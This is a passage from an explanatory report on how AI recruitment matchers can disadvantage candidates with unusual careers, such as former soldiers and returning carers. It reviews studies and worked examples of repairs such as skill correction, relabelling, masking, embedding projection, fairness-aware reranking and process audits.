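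His model shows how much of this noise is necessary. Suppose that recruiters repeatedly choose between a non-traditional candidate, who has a 60% chance of passing the interview, and a conventional one, who has a 40% chance. They choose the non-traditional candidate with probability q. The training data record only whether each person received an offer, so anyone without an interview counts as a failure. With enough data, the algorithm learns these success rates:

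non-traditional rate = q × 0.60

conventional rate = (1 - q) × 0.40

The algorithm then always picks the type with the higher rate.

| How often recruiters choose the non-traditional candidate (q) | Non-traditional rate | Conventional rate | Algorithm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.40 | Conventional |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.28 | Conventional |
| 45% | 0.27 | 0.22 | Non-traditional |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.20 | Non-traditional |

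The turning point comes when recruiters give the better candidate a chance 40% of the time. Below that rate, the algorithm's choices pass the interview less often than the recruiters' choices do. At 30%, for example, the recruiters' pass rate is 46%, while the algorithm never gives the better candidate a chance and has a pass rate of 40%. At 45%, the recruiters' pass rate is 49% and the algorithm's is 60%.

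Less noise is needed to reveal a larger difference in ability. If the conventional candidate's chance of passing were only 20%, the turning point would fall to 25%. Even above the turning point, the algorithm underestimates the non-traditional candidate unless recruiters choose at random. At 45%, it estimates the ratio between the two at 1.23, when the true ratio is 1.5.

The condition can be hard to meet. In the earlier hypothetical example of selective labels, recruiters interviewed 10% of conventional applicants and 2% of non-traditional ones. An algorithm that counted applicants who were not interviewed as failures would favour the non-traditional group only if they were more than five times as likely to pass as the conventional group. Since 30% of the conventional group would pass, the non-traditional pass rate would have to exceed 150%, which is impossible.

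The noise in recruiters' selections must also be unrelated to ability. If recruiters let through only the unusual candidates who impressed them in ways the data don't record, the algorithm will overestimate other unusual candidates. And noise in selection can't correct for heavily biased interviews, because the recorded outcomes would be wrong too. *Hiring as Exploration* deliberately gave a bonus to candidates whose quality was uncertain, rather than relying on noise.

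Before training starts, an examiner can check for this kind of noise by comparing how often each recruiter selected people without degrees, provided the employer assigned applications to recruiters more or less at random. Rates of 2%, 9% and 15% would suggest that the data contain some useful noise, while a rate of 2% for every recruiter would be a bad sign. Very consistent, expert recruiters may therefore provide worse training data than inconsistent ones. A model that copies consistent bias will also agree closely with past decisions, so a high score on past data doesn't show that the model is unbiased.

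Cowgill's reasoning probably applies to embedding models trained on recruiters' decisions, since their training data has the same problem of missing outcomes. However, his model assumes that the algorithm learns each group's average success rate. Contrastive training works differently, so the same turning point may not apply.

### A matcher that ignores dates and colleges

*Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2025) examines a recruitment company's matching system, which combines semantic similarity with fixed rules. The researchers interviewed two recruiters and a developer, then mapped which information reached each step. For every unfair outcome they could think of, they checked whether the map showed a path to it from something in the CV.

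They found nothing in the matcher that would lower the score of someone with an irregular career. It does not use the dates or lengths of past jobs, so it would not detect C's four-year break. In their view, a varied career gives the system more skills and experience to match. They also found nothing that penalised second-language writers or graduates of little-known institutions, partly because the software does not extract the names of colleges or employers.

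This is useful contrary evidence because it concerns a semantic matcher in real use. It shows that a penalty for gaps is a design choice. A developer can remove the penalty by leaving out the data, but the matcher then treats ten weeks in a job the same as ten years.

The conclusion about wording is less convincing. Leaving out college names doesn't help a candidate whose skills are phrased unusually. Brännström and colleagues list information loss during extraction and misalignment in the similarity score as potential biases. The system also keeps job titles, so "quartermaster" is part of the comparison. If the software fails to connect it with logistics, B will score lower even though the comparison ignores B's dates and education.

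They also had no data on who was shortlisted, so they could identify possible routes to unfairness but not measure outcomes. One remaining route inside the matcher was a rule that gives higher scores to people who live near the employer. Outside the matcher, recruiters and clients could still mark candidates down for a gap. The interviews also showed that recruiters did not know the tool discarded their job description whenever the client had supplied one, a problem that testing the model alone would miss. A recruiter who added "army supply experience welcome" might have had no effect on the ranking.

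### Migrant applicants and AI interviews

Human screeners can also be the main source of bias. Barbareschi and Miserocchi (2026) studied more than 250,000 applications to Restworld, an Italian job-matching service for hotels and restaurants, as the platform moved from human shortlisting to a mix of humans and AI, and then to AI. Human reviewers were significantly less likely to shortlist migrants, even after accounting for detailed differences between workers and jobs. The penalty varied widely between reviewers.

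The AI favoured applicants with stronger experience, job stability and good results in a preliminary assessment. Humans gave more weight to the presentation of the CV and to signs that the applicant was a native speaker. After the AI was introduced, interview and hiring rates rose for both migrants and natives.

This is encouraging for someone with foreign training and a plainly written CV. But the shortlists also became much longer, which would raise everyone's chances even if the choices were no fairer. If the share shortlisted rose from 20% to 40% for natives and from 10% to 20% for migrants, both groups would gain, but migrants would still be shortlisted at half the rate of natives. Barbareschi and Miserocchi do not say in their summary how much the gap narrowed or whether the AI used embeddings. The weight on job stability could also hurt seasonal workers and people like C.

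Some employers avoid the problem of CV wording by interviewing candidates before anyone screens their CVs. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job to ordinary CV screening or to an interview with an AI system. Recruiters then chose 35 people from each group for a final human interview. Among those chosen from the AI interview group, 54% passed, compared with 34% from the CV screening group. The 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 24 points, so it could be due to chance.

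The AI route tended to select younger people with less experience and fewer advanced credentials. That helps people without a master's degree, but it may not help a 45-year-old leaving the army. Only 24% of those invited completed the AI interview, so an employer that adopts this method also needs to check who doesn't complete it.

### What applies to embeddings and graphs

Developers of embedding and graph systems have acknowledged the risk to non-traditional candidates more often than they have measured it. *JobMatchAI*, which combines embeddings with a knowledge graph, warns in its ethics statement that both may undervalue non-traditional careers and less common skill vocabularies. It recommends an audit for this but reports no results from one. Yu and colleagues, who built ConFit v2, wrote in 2025 that they knew of little work on bias in person-job matching systems. More recent audits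 still tend to focus on protected traits. For example, *Auditing Bias in AI-Based Hiring Systems* (Shkajoti, 2026) examines a Sentence-BERT matcher for nationality and gender bias.

| Claim | Closest evidence | Support for embedding or graph matching |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered wording can change a rank | Tests of embedding models and complete matchers | Direct |
| Layout can change a rank | Seshadri and colleagues on embeddings, Chen and Xiao on language models | Direct, but without results for non-traditional candidates |
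| Military wording lowers a rank | Errors in linking phrases to ESCO | Inferred |
| A missing degree lowers a rank | Iso and colleagues on college names in language models | Inferred |
| A career gap lowers a rank | The Illinois project, with a language model | Inferred, and unlikely where the system ignores dates |
| AI-written CVs rank higher | Xu and colleagues on language models | Inferred |
| Graph edges hold back career changers | The warning in *JobMatchAI* and simulations of gender segregation | Inferred |
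| Training on past hiring excludes non-traditional candidates | *Hiring as Exploration* on race, with Cowgill's experiment as contrary evidence | Inferred, and dependent on the data |

The strongest inference is that matchers penalize military wording, because researchers have already observed the kind of linking error that would cause this. The inference that they penalize career gaps is weaker, because it depends on whether the matcher uses dates at all. An examiner can often find out by asking the developer which fields the parser keeps.

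## Correcting the data, the graph and the ranking

A repair usually works best at the stage where the fault arises, because later stages can use only what earlier ones pass on. If the parser drops "ran battalion stores" from candidate B's CV, no adjustment to the final ranking will recover it.

### Repairing the extracted skills

The simplest repair is to show candidates the skills the software extracted and let them correct the list. B would delete "manage a retail store" and add "manage warehouse stock". This costs the employer little, but candidates whose CVs the software handles worst have the most to correct, and some candidates will overstate their skills. Forster and colleagues also warn that people who enter skills by hand may leave some out or misunderstand the categories. Showing the original phrase beside each extracted skill helps.

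A correction form can fail without anyone noticing, for example if the matcher keeps using an old copy of the profile. The examiner should correct a test profile and check that its rank changes. Comparing the share of each group that finishes the form is also useful. If 60% of conventional candidates finish it and only 30% of non-traditional candidates do, the form could widen the gap between the groups.

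Phrases that match nothing need a different fix, because the right entry may not exist. At the freelance marketplace Malt, Jouffroy and colleagues use a language model to check whether each phrase means the same as the entry it was linked to. For example, "web project management" is first linked to the broader "project management". The model rejects that link and proposes a new name. Phrases with the same proposed name form a new entry in the next pass. If the model rejects more than half the phrases under an entry, a person reviews that entry.

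The process recovers only phrases that the model classifies as skills. The largest share of Malt's rejections, 31.9%, came from low match scores, and a real but unusual skill like B's could easily be rejected for the same reason. Someone who knows the work should therefore read a sample of the rejected phrases. Sorting them by frequency alone would leave rare military terms at the bottom of the list.

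Once a reviewer knows what a phrase means, adding it to the ontology as a synonym corrects its mapping for every candidate who uses it. The developer should add the whole phrase, "battalion stores", because linking "stores" alone to warehouse work would create new errors for shop workers. Rerunning the conventional phrases from the earlier ontology check will show whether the new synonym has caused such errors.

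A crosswalk does the same job for whole occupations or qualifications. O\*NET's website has one that links US military job codes to civilian occupations, and in Europe the national ENIC-NARIC centres advise on how foreign qualifications compare with domestic ones. But a crosswalk gives everyone with the same code the same skills. B may have run a storeroom but never booked a lorry, so the software should offer these skills as suggestions for B to confirm. Little published evidence shows how much crosswalks change rankings, so an employer should compare B's rank with and without one.

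Keeping the original text beside the normalised skills limits the damage from errors that nobody has found yet. In the earlier example, the wrong link for "ran battalion stores" cut B's skill score from 1.00 to 0.67. If the system averages that score with a text similarity of 0.80, B's combined score falls from 0.90 to about 0.73, which is half the drop in the skill score. But the text also contains names, college names and gendered wording that a list of skills would leave out, so the developer may have to mask those first.

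### A two-stage proposal

Forster and colleagues propose a framework that combines several of these checks. They have not tested it as a complete system, so there are no results showing whether it works.

The first stage builds the candidate's profile. It includes a skill-distribution audit, which calculates each group's share of every skill's assignments and flags skills where that share is far from the group's share of all profiles. In the paper's hypothetical example, 87% of past "cleaning" assignments went to profiles coded as female and 91% of "electrical engineering" assignments went to profiles coded as male, including cases where one interview mentioned both skills.

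A skewed share doesn't prove that the software made a mistake, since more women may really have done cleaning work. The framework therefore adds tests in which the examiner swaps gendered expressions in a transcript, or inserts stereotyped phrases, and extracts the skills again. For B, a useful version would compare how often the software assigns "stock control" to former soldiers and to civilians whose CVs describe running a storeroom.

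The findings then fall into two types. "Hard constraints" block a profile until someone corrects or reviews it. They cover missing required fields, unresolved contradictions and profiles that clearly misrepresent someone in a way tied to a protected trait. "Soft constraints" are patterns that the system logs without blocking any profile, such as a tendency to extract fewer skills from one group's interviews.

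This split is sensible because it keeps serious errors from reaching recruiters without stopping the whole system over every small difference. But Forster and colleagues acknowledge that strict rules may prevent candidates from being recommended, and non-traditional candidates seem especially at risk. If "degree" is a required field, candidate B's profile may never get through, and candidate C's four-year break could look like missing data. "No degree" and "career break" should be valid answers, and the employer should track how long profiles from each group stay blocked.

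In the second stage, three software agents rank the possible matches, representing the interests of the candidate, the company and the regulator. A voting rule then combines their rankings, and different rules can put different matches first. Suppose the candidate's and company's agents both rank four matches in the order W, X, Y, Z, and the regulator's agent ranks them X, Y, Z, W. A majority rule puts W first because two of the three agents do. A Borda count, which gives three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for fourth, puts X first with seven points to W's six.

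If the combined ranking breaks a fairness threshold, the system tries other weights or voting rules before releasing it. It also logs smaller deviations, which can reveal a gradual drift. But a system that keeps trying rules until a ranking passes may eventually find one that passes by luck, so the log should record every attempt.

### Changing the training labels

If able people are labelled as poor matches in the training data, the developer can look for those labels and correct them. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, did this for general search data, where a false negative is a passage that answers a question but is labelled irrelevant. A cheap language model checked all the hard negatives, and a more expensive one rechecked those it flagged. In the largest dataset, more than half the training questions had at least one false negative.

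They then retrained a small embedding model in several ways and measured its ranking quality with nDCG on 16 test collections. Seven covered subjects that were not in the training data.

| Treatment of false negatives | All 16 collections | Seven unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.508 | 0.425 |
| Delete the whole training example | 0.506 | 0.423 |
| Delete only the false negative | 0.511 | 0.431 |
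| Relabel it as a positive | 0.515 | 0.445 |

Relabelling false negatives worked best. In a job matcher, deleting B's false negative would stop training from pushing B's CV away from the vacancy, while relabelling it as a positive would pull the CV and the vacancy together.

The gains are modest, though, and judging whether someone can do a job is harder than judging whether a passage answers a question. Language models can get even the easier task wrong. *ARHN* (2026) compared three open models with human assessors on 500 pairs and found agreement of 0.31 to 0.37 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

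Relabelling could widen the gap between groups. Suppose reviewers find that 12 of 100 conventional candidates labelled as negatives could do the job, as could 30 of 100 non-traditional candidates with the same label. A language model trained on many ordinary logistics CVs but few military ones might correctly relabel 10 of the 12 but only 8 of the 30. That would leave 2 conventional and 22 non-traditional false negatives, raising the ratio of non-traditional to conventional errors from 2.5:1 to 11:1. Before retraining, the developer should compare the model's decisions with the reviewers' separately for each group.

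Rebalancing addresses a different fault, which is that some groups hardly appear among the positives. The developer gives each training pair a weight:

weight = desired share / current share

In the earlier logistics example, people without degrees made up 15% of applicants, 2% of positives and 20% of hard negatives. If the target is 15%, their positives get a weight of 0.15/0.02, or 7.5, and their hard negatives get 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. With weights calculated the same way for everyone else, people without degrees make up 15% of both sets, and a missing degree no longer predicts the label by itself. If independent reviewers have judged the applicants, the share of people without degrees among those judged able would be a better target.

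Rebalancing gives a few CVs a lot of influence, and the model may memorise them. Eight CVs with a weight of 7.5 count as much as 60 but still describe only eight careers. To check for memorisation, the developer can keep some non-traditional CVs out of training. If the ranks of the training CVs improve and those of the held-out CVs don't, rebalancing has failed.

### Masking names and other cues

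Masking removes names, pronouns and similar cues before the software embeds a CV. It suits details that have no bearing on the job. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested masking with nine embedding models and 24,000 synthetic profiles that included short biographies. A classifier could identify gender from the original biographies and other CV data at least 97% of the time. After masking, it was still correct 75% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

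The researchers also trained models to predict suitability scores that had a built-in gender bias. They compared masking with adversarial training, which teaches a model to predict the score while discarding information that reveals gender. The dataset also has unbiased scores, so they could count how many of the 100 best applicants by those scores each model placed in its top 100. The table gives averages across the nine models.

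| Treatment | Best men found | Best women found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 40% |
| Adversarial training | 91% | 61% |
| Masking | 82% | 66% |
| Both | 88% | 69% |

Masking narrowed the gap more than adversarial training did. Combining the two methods found more of the best applicants of either gender than masking alone, but left a slightly wider gap. Real CVs contain more varied cues than these synthetic ones, so masking may well be less effective in practice.

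*Small Changes, Big Impact* shows how much a CV can reveal without a name. The researchers asked language models to guess each person's background from anonymised CVs that still listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models' F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. With one model, removing everything except the languages hardly changed the ethnicity score of 0.97, but removing the languages too cut it to 0.13. The researchers chose strongly stereotyped details, so ordinary CVs probably reveal less. A developer could delete the language line, but for someone with foreign training it may be one of the best things on the CV.

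The same difficulty limits how much masking can help candidates with unusual careers. A developer can hide C's dates or the name of a little-known college, but deleting every military term from B's CV would remove most of the evidence that B can do the job.

The examiner can check whether masking has worked by training a simple classifier to guess each candidate's group from the masked CVs. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) does this for gender and ethnicity in German CVs, using weighted word counts. German is harder to mask than English because it marks gender in many more words. If the classifier does better than chance, cues remain in the CVs, but the matcher's ranking may not depend on them, so the examiner still needs an altered-CV test.

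### Projecting out a group direction

Projection works on the embedding instead of the text. The developer embeds pairs of CVs that differ only in a group cue, averages the differences and scales the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction u. The software then removes that direction from every embedding v:

v′ = v − (v · u)u

Suppose an embedding has three numbers, which represent logistics work, military wording and moving to a new town every two years, as soldiers often do. B is (0.6, 0.7, 0.4), the vacancy is (1, 0, 0) and the military direction u is (0, 1, 0). The dot product of B and u is 0.7, so the software subtracts 0.7 from B's second number and gets (0.6, 0, 0.4). This raises B's cosine similarity to the vacancy from 0.60 to 0.83.

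But the third number remains, and if most former soldiers score about 0.4 on it and most civilians score near zero, it still works as a proxy for military service and lowers B's score. Masking has the same weakness because it also removes only the cues that someone has identified, so deleting the word "army" would leave the frequent moves on the CV.

Calculating the direction from whole CVs would capture the average difference in both numbers, but removing that difference may not be enough. Suppose half of one group scores (1, 1) on two features and the other half scores (−1, −1), while half of a second group scores (1, −1) and the other half scores (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so there is no average difference to remove. But the product of the two scores is 1 for everyone in the first group and −1 for everyone in the second, and a reranker that combines features could pick up that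 pattern.

Newer methods are also designed to remove these patterns. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests one on short professional biographies. After the method was applied to embeddings from a DeepSeek model, a classifier was about 57% accurate at identifying gender and 76% at identifying profession. An earlier method kept only 50% to 70% accuracy for profession at a similar level of gender accuracy.

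Removing a race or gender direction can also weaken the effect of some proxies. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found differences in interview rates of up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, when language models screened CVs with realistic details about the employer. The researchers calculated race and gender directions from a separate set of simple examples, then moved every CV to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. This usually cut the difference to less than 1%. It also greatly reduced the effect of belonging to the alumni network of a historically Black college, although the examples had not mentioned colleges. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. These results are encouraging, but the study did not test embedding matchers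 or unusual careers.

Projection can also remove information about real skills. Suppose most former soldiers in the developer's sample worked in supply, so the military direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is partly logistics. Projecting it out of both B's embedding and the vacancy's would cut their similarity from 0.60 to 0.15. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) warns of a similar problem when removing gender from a CV screener, because some professions are strongly associated with one gender. It proposes SPLICE, a method intended to preserve the information the task needs.

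There may be no useful direction to remove for non-traditional candidates as a whole. Former soldiers, carers and people with foreign degrees differ from the usual candidate in different ways, and averaging those differences could produce a direction that describes none of these groups. A developer who tries projection should apply it to one group at a time and have people who know the job check that able candidates move up the ranking, rather than just anyone from the group.

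### Reranking for minimum shares

A fairness-aware reranker keeps the matcher's scores but changes the order. The best-known example in hiring is the one that Geyik and colleagues built for LinkedIn Talent Search. It fills the list from the top:

1. Set a desired share for each group.
2. At each rank k, multiply each share by k. Round down to get the group's minimum number in the top k, and round up to get its maximum.
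3. If any group is below its minimum, give the place to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from such a group.
4. Otherwise, give it to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that is below its maximum.

The earlier list of ten had non-traditional candidates at ranks 5, 8 and 10. With a desired share of 30%, the minimum is one in the top four, two in the top seven and three in the top ten. The list falls short at ranks 4 and 7, so the reranker moves the first candidate from 5th to 4th and the second from 8th to 7th. The third stays 10th. The exposure ratio rises only from 0.65 to 0.70, so a group with a guaranteed share can still get much less attention than other candidates.

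If the desired share is 40%, the same as among all applicants, the minimum is one in the top three, two in the top five, three in the top eight and four in the top ten. The three candidates move to ranks 3, 5 and 8, and the reranker moves a fourth up from below the top ten to rank 10, which pushes the conventional candidate who was 9th out of the top ten. The choice of share therefore matters more than the choice of algorithm, and it has to be defensible.

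LinkedIn tested the method on gender for three weeks in 2018, with hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half got the new ranking. The desired share of each gender was its share of the people who met the recruiter's search criteria.

| | Old ranking | Fairness-aware ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum at every rank | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worse-off gender in the top 100 | -0.259 | -0.011 |

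A skew of -0.259 means the group had about 77% of its desired share, and -0.011 means about 99%. The number of messages that recruiters sent and the number that candidates accepted did not change significantly, and LinkedIn extended the method to all its recruiter customers. This is good evidence that reranking can work on a large scale without discouraging recruiters. But it doesn't show who got hired, and reranking didn't help anyone who failed to meet the search criteria.

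The algorithm guarantees the minimums only for up to three groups. An employer that sets separate shares for people without degrees, career changers, carers and former soldiers would need another version by Geyik and colleagues, which looks several places ahead in the ranking and can revise earlier choices.

*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) is more lenient. Its reranker acts only when a group has fewer candidates in the top ranks than chance would plausibly produce. With a target of 40% and a 10% significance level, it requires at least one candidate from the group in the top five and at least two in the top nine. The list with the group's candidates at ranks 5, 8 and 10 meets these requirements, so FA\*IR would not change it.

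FA\*IR's test treats each place as an independent draw, as if every chosen candidate went back into the pool. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA\*IR*, correct this for small pools. In the earlier shortlist of 20 from 100 applicants, five of the 40 non-traditional applicants got through. The chance of five or fewer is 12.6% with independent draws but 9.9% when nobody goes back into the pool. At a 10% significance level, the shortlist passes the first test and just fails the second. (These figures are for one cut-off, and testing several would require a correction.)

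More recent work tries to change the original order as little as possible. *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (2026) discusses how to find the ranking that meets the required shares while reversing the order of the fewest pairs of candidates. The 30% repair above reverses only two pairs. Some systems combine several rankings, as the second stage of the Forster framework would. For these, Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) provide, in *Fairness in Aggregation*, the first algorithm that finds the best combined top-k list under such requirements. They warn that ordinary ways of combining rankings can make under-representation worse.

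### Does reranking only treat the symptom?

The main objection to reranking is that it leaves the faulty scores in place. Suppose B is 60th because of the "battalion stores" error. The reranker fills its minimum quota with the highest-scoring non-traditional candidates, who are probably those whose CVs look most conventional. The share of non-traditional candidates near the top rises, but B is still 60th. If retrieval missed B, the reranker can't add B to the list. A report showing the improved share could also make the employer less likely to fix the ontology.

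This is a strong objection to relying on reranking alone, but not to using it. Retraining a model can take months, and people who apply in the meantime need a fair chance too. Geyik and colleagues also point out that companies often filter the results after the model has scored them, which can undo an earlier correction. They chose to correct the final list partly for that reason, and describe the method as a "fail-safe" that can work alongside better training data.

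An employer needs group labels to rerank candidates, and the law may restrict the use of labels for traits such as race and gender. The employer should have independent reviewers assess the candidates who moved up. If they are clearly less able than those they displaced, the desired share is probably too high or the scores are unreliable within the group.

### When to explore instead

Exploration is the better choice when the employer has interviewed so few candidates of a type that it doesn't know how they would perform. Reranking can put such candidates on the list, but only the exploration bonus in *Hiring as Exploration* favors them for what the employer could learn. The bonus requires a measure of uncertainty, which cosine similarity does not provide.

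A simpler method is to reserve a few interviews for non-traditional candidates who rank below the shortlist. An employer with 50 similar vacancies could interview two such candidates per vacancy, chosen at random from those who meet the essential requirements. If 30 of these 100 candidates passed, the estimated pass rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The developer could then add the results to the training data.

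Exploration makes sense for an employer that hires often for similar jobs and records the outcomes. An employer with a single vacancy would use up interviews and have little chance to apply what it learned. Exploration also fails if recruiters skip the reserved interviews or interviewers mark unusual candidates down, so the employer should track both. It is a poor way to fix B's wrong skill link, which a reviewer can correct in minutes.

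### Choosing a repair

The stage-by-stage test with altered CVs shows where a candidate loses ground, and the remedy should start there.

| What the tests show | First repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A filter removes able people | Drop the filter or let recruiters override it | More CVs to read |
| The software misses or mislinks a skill | Candidate corrections, synonyms or a new entry | Time from candidates and experts |
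| Able people appear among the training negatives | Relabel them and retrain | Independent review |
| An irrelevant detail changes the rank | Mask it | Some useful context may go too |
| The employer has few outcomes for a group | Reserve interviews for exploration | Some interviews that lead nowhere |
| Able people still rank too low and the vacancy is open | Rerank the final list | Group labels and legal advice |

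For B, the first step is to address the synonym. For C, it is to correct the filter on recent experience, and then the reranker's treatment of the gap. Projection would be one of the last options for either, because it is hard to tell what else it removes.

The developer should make one change at a time and repeat the tests for each group, since *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* warns that a ranker can score well overall while systematically demoting one group. Suppose 90% of able candidates are conventional, and retraining raises their shortlisting rate from 80% to 83% but lowers the rate for able non-traditional candidates from 60% to 45%. The overall rate still rises from 78% to 79%, so a developer who checked only that number would release the new model.

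## Auditing the system in use and under the law

A matcher that passes every altered-CV test can still be part of a hiring process that excludes people like candidate B, the former quartermaster. Recruiters choose the search terms, filters remove people before the model scores them, and reviewers decide how much weight to give the ranking.

Suppose a recruiter searches a database for "logistics", and the search finds 90% of the civilians who could do the job but only 40% of the former soldiers who could. Even a matcher that ranks fairly can't make up for this, because it never receives most of the qualified former soldiers. Adding "quartermaster" and "stores" to the search could help them more than a better model would.

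Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search more than 180,000 CVs by keyword, job title and location, with filters for education level, work experience and salary expectations (Kaya and Bogers, 2026, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*). The system hides names, photos, birth dates and gender, which guards against some kinds of bias but doesn't help candidates whom an education filter has already removed.

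### How closely people follow a ranking

Employers often present human review as the safeguard against a biased matcher. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so anyone who rejected that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

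The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. To set a realistic level of bias, they had three embedding models rank CVs by cosine similarity, then recommended White candidates at the rate the models favored them. In other rounds, they reversed that bias or recommended candidates from only one group. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates.

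| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One White and one non-White candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Biased towards White candidates, as the embedding models were | 75% | 70% |
| The same bias reversed | 25% | 23% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Non-White candidates only | 9% | 14% |

At the realistic level of bias, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They followed it slightly less closely only when it recommended a single group. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, they were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates.

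The experiment probably overstates how readily a recruiter would accept a bad recommendation. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate. The analysis also excluded the 15% of trials in which someone chose the unqualified candidate. But B's case may be close to the one tested, because a reviewer who can't tell whether army supply work is as good as civilian experience has little reason to overrule the software.

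The study does not cover career gaps. People who checked the CVs beforehand said they judged quality partly by job dates, so Wilson and colleagues removed the dates. Removing them was sensible for a test of race, but the checkers' comments suggest that reviewers might mark down candidate C, the returning carer, even without the software's influence.

Some evidence also favours human review. Kaya and Bogers examined 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, where recruiters could look at AI recommendations before searching or skip them. Lists that recruiters made alone were fairer by gender than the AI's lists. The fairest lists came from recruiters who assessed the recommendations and then searched for more people. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly by how difficult the job seemed, so the vacancies handled in each way may have differed.

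The two results are compatible. Participants in the American experiment could only choose from the five CVs on the screen, while the Danish recruiters could look for people the AI had missed and viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy. Human review seems to help most when reviewers have time and a second way to find candidates.

An employer can measure how much recruiters rely on the ranking by having a second recruiter judge the top 50 CVs for a random sample of vacancies, in random order and without seeing the ranks. If recruiters who see the ranking contact B's group much less often than those who don't, the ranking is influencing them. Counting how often recruiters contact the top candidates is weak evidence of reliance, because they would also contact those candidates often if the ranking were good.

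### The Barcelona Activa audit

The fullest published audit of a whole process is of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and send shortlists to employers. Galdón-Clavell divides the process into seven stages.

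| Stage | What happens | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | The employer sends its requirements and the pay | A procedure for checking the requirements |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes the vacancy | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns requirements into search terms | A record of the terms |
| 4. Search | TalentClue filters and ranks candidates | The matching method and a record of the filters used |
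| 5. Results | TalentClue returns some profiles | A record of who was left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst reviews the profiles and picks | Reasons for each choice |
| 7. Employer | The employer interviews and decides | Systematic data on outcomes |

Overall, men and women did about equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The hiring figure may be incomplete because the agency did not collect outcomes systematically. Gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell split shortlisting rates by type of job.

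| Group compared | Shortlisted | Comparison group shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, pay below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Women and men, €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Women and men, above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Women and men, part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Women and men, full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Other EU and Spanish candidates | 5.80% | 10.27% | 0.56 |
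| Non-EU and Spanish candidates | 6.48% | 10.27% | 0.63 |

The salary results need some caution because the three salary bands must leave out many entries, probably vacancies with no recorded pay. Otherwise, men's overall shortlisting rate of 11.89% could not be higher than their rate in every band. Women were also matched to vacancies with lower minimum pay than men were in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was significant in 12.

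Candidates with degrees or higher vocational training were 40% to 42% less likely to reach a shortlist than those who had only finished secondary school, contrary to the usual worry that lacking a degree hurts a candidate. Galdón-Clavell suggests that many vacancies were entry-level or that analysts screened out people who seemed overqualified. But the comparison pools all vacancies, so it can't show that B would beat a graduate for the same job. People who had started but not finished a course did as badly as graduates, so a shorter education was not always an advantage.

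The rates by origin are more relevant to foreign training, but the data record where people came from, not where they studied. The gap widened at the next step, when the agency forwarded 0.518% of Spanish candidates to employers, 0.200% of other EU candidates and 0.077% of non-EU candidates. Galdón-Clavell calls these results indicative, because 14.5% of entries gave no origin and the analysis doesn't control for language or the recognition of qualifications. The paper also gives the size of the non-EU group as 242, which is too small to produce a rate of 0.077%, or about one in 1,300.

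Gaps in the data make results for other groups hard to interpret. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force but do not appear in the data, which could mean exclusion or just that someone cut the dataset off at 55. Non-binary candidates reached a shortlist in 10 of 285 entries (3.51%), less than a third of men's rate, but the sample is small.

The results also changed over time, which an audit of a single year would have missed. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both men's and women's rates would only have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so women's relative position seems to have improved too.

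TalentClue did not disclose whether it matches exact words, similar spellings, meanings or a combination, and the dataset had no information on candidates' skills or work experience. The audit therefore can't show whether an embedding lowered anyone's rank, or even whether TalentClue used one. It also can't separate the platform's effect from the analysts' choices and the mix of candidates.

### Getting information from the vendor

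Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies make access to documentation, evaluation results and operating data a condition of purchase. The advice also suits private employers, because a vendor has less reason to cooperate after the sale. The contract should require the vendor to disclose which CV fields the parser keeps and how each filter works, to provide every applicant's score and rank, including those of applicants the system excluded, and to give notice before each update.

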